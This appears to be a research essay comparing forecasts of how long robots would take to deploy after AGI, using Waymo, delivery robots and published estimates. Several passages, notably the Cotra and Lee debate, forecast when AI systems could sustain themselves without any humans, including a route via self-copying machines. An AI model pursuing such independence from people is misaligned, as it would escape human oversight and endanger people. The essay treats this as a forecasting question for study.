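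A driver who cost $20 an hour and took eight hours a day to cover the same 120 miles would cost $58,000 a year, not counting the car. On these figures, adding a Waymo in a city that already has the service could be cheaper than adding a taxi with a driver. The vehicle makes up more than half of the estimated cost, and Waymo hopes to get the vehicle's price below $50,000, according to Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*. That would cut the total to about 76 cents a mile. Baidu, a Chinese rival, already pays $28,000 to $30,000 per vehicle.

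None of this covers developing the software or opening new cities, and investors are paying for both. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division has other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. An industry can grow before cost parity when investors expect later profits to cover the early losses.

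Waymo had about 1% of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending two years after its limited launch there in August 2021, according to Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025*. By June 2026, it had 15% of bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to estimates by the data firm YipitData, reported in Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026).

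A year earlier, The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) had cited YipitData for a 27% share in San Francisco. Darth Sahara explains that the area used to calculate the share has changed as the service has expanded, so figures from different dates aren't directly comparable. Because a company can have a large share in the middle of a city but a small one across the whole region, Waymo probably didn't lose almost half its market.

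The fleet figures for 2025 come from S&P Global (2025), those for February from Human Progress, and those for June from Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). The October figures and the plans come from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

| Date | Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,500 |
| November 2025 | 2,500 |
| February 2026 | 3,000 |
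| June 2026 | 3,500 |
| October 2026 | 4,000 |
| End of 2026 (reported plan) | 8,000 |
| End of 2027 (reported plan) | 20,000 |

The fleet doubled about once a year from May 2025 to October 2026, but grew by only 60% in the last eleven months. The plan would require it to double in about ten weeks and then grow 2.5-fold in a year. Weekly rides rose from more than 400,000 in February to more than 500,000 in June. In February, Waymo's co-chief executive expected 1 million a week by the end of the year, according to Sherwood News.

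A larger fleet doesn't always do more work. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, and Waymo may also have been preparing for new areas. September was still its busiest month in the state, with about 357,000 rides a week, 50% more than a year earlier.

All three dates depend on how broadly one defines the job.

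| Date | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Part of Phoenix, with some remote help: October 2020 | Anywhere a person can drive: not yet |
| Cost parity | One more car compared with a paid driver: perhaps already | All costs, including development and expansion: probably not yet |
| Deployment scale | 10% of ride-hailing in San Francisco: by mid-2025 | 10% of US ride-hailing: after 2030, if JPMorgan is right |

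The last entry is based on JPMorgan's forecast, cited by Sherwood News, that Waymo will have 7% of the US market by 2030, which the bank's analysts thought might be too low. Waymo reached a tenth of the San Francisco market less than five years after its first public service, while charging more than human drivers and probably losing money. Deployment scale therefore seems to have come before cost parity on the broad test in that city.

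### Why delivery robots spread more slowly

Starship's sidewalk robots arguably reached their capability date years ago but are still uncommon. They are much simpler than a driverless car. Lee describes them as boxes on wheels that deliver lunch at four miles an hour, and he doesn't think they needed a major hardware breakthrough.

Thin profits, one of the causes Lee suggests, may explain much of the difference from Waymo. A lunch delivery earns far less than a taxi ride, so frequent repairs can use up a delivery robot's income, and investors have less reason to fund years of losses. If so, even a robot that works well could spread slowly in any job that pays little per hour. However, one company's history is not enough evidence to confirm this explanation.

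### How much AGI would change

Binder argues that Waymo expands slowly because it has to map each new city and write custom software for it, which an AI with human-level intelligence wouldn't need. A taxi driver who moves from Phoenix to Denver can start work within days. On this view, much of the delay in deploying robotaxis comes from the limits of today's AI and would disappear after AGI.

Opening new areas already seems to be getting easier. Waymo operated in six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by late October, according to Hong. In one week that month it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The fleet grew by only a third between February and October, so Waymo now has fewer cars per city. City-by-city engineering may no longer be its main constraint, in which case eliminating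 that work would help less than Binder suggests.

Lee expects it will take years for most taxis to become driverless, because Waymo still has to get approval and someone has to build the cars. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties in August 2026, while New York and Illinois block driverless cars altogether, according to Sacra. AGI could prepare an application in an afternoon, but a regulator might still want evidence from real roads. At Waymo's recent pace in California, collecting 100 million miles of driving data would take nine months, and better driving software would not shorten that without more cars.

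Much of the repair work would also remain after AGI. AGI could diagnose a faulty sensor remotely and take over from the 70 assistants, but until robots could replace the sensor, a mechanic would have to do it. Building factories would also take time, even if AGI planned them.

Robotaxis are an imperfect guide to other robots. Robotaxis drive among strangers on public roads, where a mistake can kill someone, so approval takes longer than it would for a robot behind a barrier in a warehouse. But Waymo could buy finished cars from an industry that already made tens of millions a year and add its own computers and sensors, while humanoid makers have no such industry to buy from. Forecasts based on robotaxis may therefore overestimate how long software and approval would take after AGI, and underestimate how long manufacturing would take.

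For humanoids, Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with all the abilities of a person and 100 million to a billion robots that are cost-effective and easy to repair. That estimate already includes the time to make them affordable, so a forecaster who adds a separate delay for cost parity counts that time twice. The estimate is also based on industries run by people, and AGI could speed up at least the design and planning.

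Binder thinks the delays would mostly overlap. Producing enough robots would take several years anyway. During that time, AGI could learn where the first designs failed and improve them, while people did the tasks that robots couldn't. Some companies are already building factories before the robots are capable enough. Binder notes that Figure and 1X have each opened factories that can make about 10,000 robots a year.

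How much time this saves depends on whether the early robots have the right bodies. If humanoid output doubles every year from 50,000 in 2026, about 370,000 will exist by the end of 2028. If AGI arrived then and the robots lacked only the right software, an update could put many of them to work within weeks. That would still be less than a tenth of the number needed to do 10% of US physical work. If the robots needed stronger hands or tougher joints, manufacturers would first have to refit them and the factories, and the delays would partly add up again instead of overlapping.

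The overlap also depends on when AGI arrives. Binder expects that if AGI arrives in 2036, millions of robots could already be at work and the industry making them could be much larger, leaving less to build afterward. A forecaster who moves the AGI date from 2028 to 2036 should therefore shorten the deployment lag, so that the robot date moves later by less than eight years.

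## Published estimates compared on the same definitions

Only two of the ten estimates in the table below are robotics lags as published, because they start from the time when AI can do people's remote work. The others start from the date of writing or from a time when robots can already do the job.

One of the two comes from Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts. Newman claimed that once AI can handle most knowledge work, highly capable robots will follow "within a few years at most". When a reader asked how plausible that was, Newman gave three reasons. Robot software is already improving with the methods that worked for language models, AI that could do most knowledge work would speed this up, and investors would pour in money once general robots looked close. Newman also called the argument handwaving. (The scenario *AI 2027* likewise assumes a short lag.)

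The table also includes a figure from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), the source of Binder's account of how today's economy would shift to building machines. Its timeline starts when robots and AI can replace all human workers. If factories then run around the clock, about 20 million robots would be in use after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

| Author and date | Starting event | End point | Figure | Robot capability assumed? |
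|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2025 | Robots can do many physical jobs | Output of 1 billion robots a year | Perhaps under 5 years with converted car plants, 17 years at one doubling a year | Yes |
| Forethought, 2025 | Full automation of physical work | | Robots double in about a year at first | Yes |
| Denain and Rivière, April 2026 | Surge in demand at the end of 2027 | Yearly humanoid output at the end of 2030 | 5–10 million plausible | Yes |
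| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, 2026 | Full automation | Robots in use | 20 million around year 4, hundreds of millions by year 8 | Yes |
| Binder, August 2026 | AGI | Output of tens of millions of robots | A few years | No, Binder argues for it |
| Newman in Second Thoughts | AI can do most knowledge work | Highly capable robots | A few years at most | No |
| Brooks, September 2025 | Date of writing | First profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity | More than 10 years | No |
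| Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | Date of writing | Self-sufficient AI population | More likely than not within 10 years | No |
| Lee in Cotra and Lee, 2026 | Date of the debate | Self-sufficient AI population | Median of 50 years | No |
| Lee in Cotra and Lee, 2026 | Working prototype with all the characteristics of a person | 100 million to 1 billion cost-effective, easily repaired robots | 10–20 years | Yes |

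Forethought's end point is blank because a doubling time can't be converted to a date without a starting number and a target. For example, growing from 5 million robots to 100 million takes 4.3 doublings, which is a little over four years if each doubling takes one year and 13 years if each takes three.

Lee gives two estimates, 10–20 years and 50 years. The two are consistent because the shorter one starts from a robot that doesn't exist yet and ends before AI can do without people. Quoting only the shorter estimate could make Lee sound almost as optimistic as Cotra.

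### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In a conversation moderated by Collier, Cotra and Lee both forecast when AI systems could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Because they answered the same question, different end points can't explain the gap between their main forecasts.

Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years and could easily happen sooner. In January, she had written in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five. Lee considers 20 years the shortest plausible timeline and gives less than a 10% chance of it happening by then. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. His estimates imply at least a 40% chance that it happens between 2046 and 2076, and a 30 to 40% chance that it happens later.

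Lee and Cotra disagree much less about AI itself. Lee wrote on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years, but he thought it wouldn't have enough bodies to operate. If those abilities arrived in 2036, his median date for self-sufficient AI would imply a lag of about 40 years. Cotra expects companies to automate physical and software work in parallel, which would leave a lag of a few years at most. Nearly all of the 40-year gap between their medians could therefore come from their disagreement about the robotics lag.

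However, some of it may not concern robots, because Cotra's forecast also covers a second route, in which AI far more intelligent than people directs laboratory research and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks a very low probability for this is hard to justify. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight. Airplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch, and a steel and plastic hand may have similar trouble matching a living one. Cotra gives no separate date for the robot route. That date must be later than her overall one, though perhaps not by much.

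The two disagree less about how fast robots could multiply once good ones exist than their medians suggest. Lee accepts that production would then be predictable, and his estimate of 10 to 20 years implies fast growth. Growing from a first batch of 1,000 robots to 100 million in that time takes 16.6 doublings, or one every 7 to 14 months. Lee also says that if companies could put humanoids into a growing share of jobs, the share might reach 100% after a decade or so.

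The number of robots is therefore unlikely to rule out Cotra's date. She thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of robots. If humanoid output doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, about 50 million would be in use by the end of 2035. They might not be good enough, though, so Lee's doubts about hands and repairs matter more than factory capacity.

They also disagree about whether companies would bother to automate the last jobs. Collier suggested that the incentive is much stronger at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, than it was for sidewalk delivery. Lee wasn't sure. Replacing the workers would save their salaries, but he doubted it would make the plants run much faster, because he assumes most of the routine work is already automated and people are there to fix machines. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more plants.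 AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, and she expects demand to outgrow it within a year or two. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that the limit is expertise that is hard to write down or move to another country.

Cotra expects slow adoption to add no more than a couple of years. One reason she gives in Planned Obsolescence is that the AI industry has few regulations and no consumers to win over, and an AI company can take over the work of suppliers that are slow to automate. This seems a reasonable answer to Lee's examples of Waymo and Starship, which have to deal with regulators and thin margins. It is a weaker answer for mines and power lines, because an AI company would find it harder to take over their work than a chip designer's.

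Cotra thinks that end points short of full self-sufficiency may be more useful to policymakers. She suggested one in which an AI population depends on only a thousand unskilled people following its instructions, but Lee thought it would take tens of millions. He added that if a thousand humanoid bodies were enough, AI could make do with robots that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. An end point that requires fewer bodies can be reached with worse robots, so it could come sooner even if robot technology improved no faster.

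### A 2023 forecast that combined all three dates

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, a single number that covers capability, cost and scale. They listed ten steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step to achieve by 2043 | Probability | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
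| Invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Capability |
| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | Capability |
| Run AGI for under $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | Cost |
| Invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | Capability, cost and scale |
| Massively expand the supply of chips and power | 46% | Scale |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | Outside events |
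| Avoid derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | Outside events |
| Avoid derailment by wars | 70% | Outside events |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | Outside events |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | Outside events |
| All ten | 0.4% | |

In *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* (2023), Newman objected to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's end point, which required the systems to "already exist and be deployed at scale". As Newman points out, that makes their 0.4% a forecast of human-level robots, bodies included, being available in large numbers for less than $25 an hour by 2043. It is of little use for predicting when a single AGI will first work in a laboratory, and reading it as the chance of inventing AGI by then would be a serious misunderstanding.

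Newman argues that AGI would have no single moment of proof like the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. A system might be brilliant but cost $1,000 an hour, or be cheap but need constant supervision, or work well while factories had built bodies for only a few copies. Newman lists ten such dimensions and asks forecasters for a map of the rollout instead of one date. Which part matters depends on the concern. A few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to help design a biological weapon, while massive changes to the economy would require many millions, probably with bodies.

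The 0.4% is low partly because of its end point. Without the steps for cost, robots, and chips and power, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to 9%, more than 20 times the published figure. The 9% is only a rough guide to the chance of AGI in the laboratory, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose each probability with the earlier steps in mind.

Robots contribute little to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's low estimate, which rises only from 0.4% to 0.7% when the robot step alone is removed. They gave cheap, good robots at scale a 60% chance by 2043, if AGI was already cheap to run by then. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance by about the same time. Those end points differ too, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may well have been more optimistic about robots than Lee is.

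They gave their lowest probability, 16%, to the cost of running the AI falling far enough. Newman estimated in the same 2023 essay that better chips and algorithms made a given level of AI about ten times cheaper every two years. At that rate, the cost of a system would fall from $1,000 an hour to $25 in a little over three years and to $1 in six. Todd's assumption of a threefold fall each year gives almost the same result. If the first AGI costs no more than $1,000 an hour, computing costs would delay cost parity by years rather than decades.

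Because ten probabilities are multiplied together, slight pessimism about each step also greatly lowers the result. If every probability were ten percentage points higher, capped at 100%, the result would be 2.3%, almost six times as high. People also find it hard to imagine a world where the first few steps have succeeded, and may judge the later steps by present conditions. If AI could already do any job cheaply, investors would be far more willing to pay for chips, power stations and robots than they were in 2023.

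Newman's estimates show how much the end point matters. In 2023 Newman expected the whole process, from the first AGI in a laboratory to use across the economy, to take years and "probably decades". In Second Thoughts, Newman puts capable robots a few years after AI that can do most knowledge work. The two estimates are compatible, but a survey of published lags could list Newman among the most or the least optimistic forecasters, depending on which estimate it used.

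### The same forecasts, measured to 100 million robots

Several estimates in the first table can be converted to a common end point of 100 million robots in use without changing their other assumptions. The converted figures below are not the forecasters' own.

Denain and Rivière consider production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible at the end of 2030, which would put about 3 to 5 million in use by then. If production then doubled every 10 to 16 months, as they estimate it would for established robot types in a surge, the number in use would pass 100 million between the summer of 2033 and the summer of 2035, about 5½ to 7½ years after the surge begins. If production at the end of 2030 were instead the 1.5 to 3 million a year they consider clearly achievable, reaching 100 million would take 7 to 10 years from the start of the surge.

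Under this extension, factories would be building 55 to 90 million humanoids a year by the time 100 million were in use. The top of that range matches the world's annual car output. But an expanded supply of precision reducers might support at most 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. If output stayed at that level and each robot lasted five years, the number in use would level off at 75 million.

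On Todd's faster path, production reaches a billion robots a year in five years. If output grew at a steady percentage rate, 100 million robots would be in use after a little over four years, when factories were building about 200 million a year. On the slower path, with output doubling yearly from 10,000 and each robot lasting three years, reaching 100 million in use would take about 13 years. Starting from the roughly 50,000 expected in 2026 would cut that to between 10 and 11 years.

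Tesla's plans lend some support to the faster path. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, the company talks of converting a car line to build a million Optimus robots a year. But the essay also says Tesla promised ten thousand for the previous year and did not deliver them.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the number of robots eventually doubles about once a year. Starting from 20 million in year 4, it would pass 100 million a little after year 6. That version of the model assumes a new factory starts producing as soon as it is paid for. With construction delays of four to six months, electricity output takes about 4 years to double instead of 2.4. If the delays slowed robot growth as much, the number of robots would pass 100 million around year 8.

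| Forecast | Published figure | Time to 100 million in use |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, converted car plants | 1 billion a year in under 5 years | A little over 4 years |
| Denain and Rivière, plausible range | 5–10 million a year after 3 years | 5½–7½ years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* | 20 million in use around year 4 | 6–8 years |
| Todd, one doubling a year | 1 billion a year in 17 years | About 13 years |
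| Lee, from a working prototype | 100 million to 1 billion in use in 10–20 years | 10–20 years |

The apparent disagreement between Todd's estimates and Denain and Rivière's shrinks the most. Their published output figures differ by a factor of 100 or more, but their estimates of the time to reach 100 million robots in use differ by only one to three years. When output doubles every few months, a hundredfold difference in output can correspond to a small difference in time.

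The agreement among the top three rows is weaker evidence than it looks because all three assume capable robots and enough demand to keep factories expanding. Two of them also depend on growth continuing well beyond today's supply of parts. Todd's two paths differ by almost nine years even though they share a starting event and end point. The remaining dispute there is whether existing factories can switch to robots quickly, which no change of definition will settle.

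Binder doubts that the number of robots is the main constraint. In the transition model, energy and raw materials are harder to expand, so Binder uses electricity output as the best single guide to the size of the economy. Electricity output doubles in roughly four to five years with realistic construction delays and saving, and still within seven years if people save only 30% of their income and factories take a year to build. By this measure, the economy could change enormously before there are 100 million robots.

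Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years remains longer than most of the others, partly because it includes the time to turn an expensive, fragile prototype into a robot that businesses want to buy. If building 100 million robots takes 5½ to 7½ years, as in the extension of Denain and Rivière's forecast, Lee's range leaves 2½ to 14½ years for making the prototype cheap and durable. A gap of 2½ years would hardly be a disagreement, but 14½ years would mean that Lee expects durability and repair to take longer to solve than mass production.

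Measuring the deployment lag from AGI means adding the capability lag back. If Newman's "few years at most" means up to three, adding it to the 5½ to 7½ years gives a total of 5½ to 10½ years. The total would be toward the lower end if the two periods mostly overlapped, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* predicts.

### The same forecasts, stopped at the first capable robot

Moving the end point back to capability narrows the gap between Cotra and Lee but probably doesn't close it. Cotra allows at most a couple of years between AI having the necessary abilities and the industry putting them to use. If self-sufficient AI arrives at the start of 2036, robots able to do the physical work of AI production would exist by then, perhaps as early as 2034.

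Lee doesn't say when he expects the prototype. His median for self-sufficient AI falls in 2076. If AI gets there using robots, 100 million of them would presumably have to be in place first, and he puts that 10 to 20 years after the prototype. The prototype would then have to exist by some time between 2056 and 2066. (This treats medians as fixed dates, which can mislead.)

On those figures, Cotra and Lee could differ by as much as 20 to 32 years on when the first capable robot arrives, compared with 40 years for self-sufficient AI. The gap could also be much smaller, because Lee thinks scattered jobs and unwritten knowledge would keep people necessary after robots were common. If those problems took another 20 years to solve, his date for the first capable robot would fall between 2036, which is Cotra's date, and 2046.

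We would need Lee's estimate of when a prototype will be able to do everything a person can, regardless of cost, to tell how much the forecasters disagree about robots. He describes today's humanoids as nowhere near good enough, which suggests he expects a long wait. Brooks would probably agree, since he expects even minimally dexterous humanoids to take until after 2035 to become profitable. Newman and Binder expect a short wait after AGI, mainly because they think AI itself would solve most of what is missing. This disagreement would remain whichever end point was used, even if all four agreed on when AGI would arrive.
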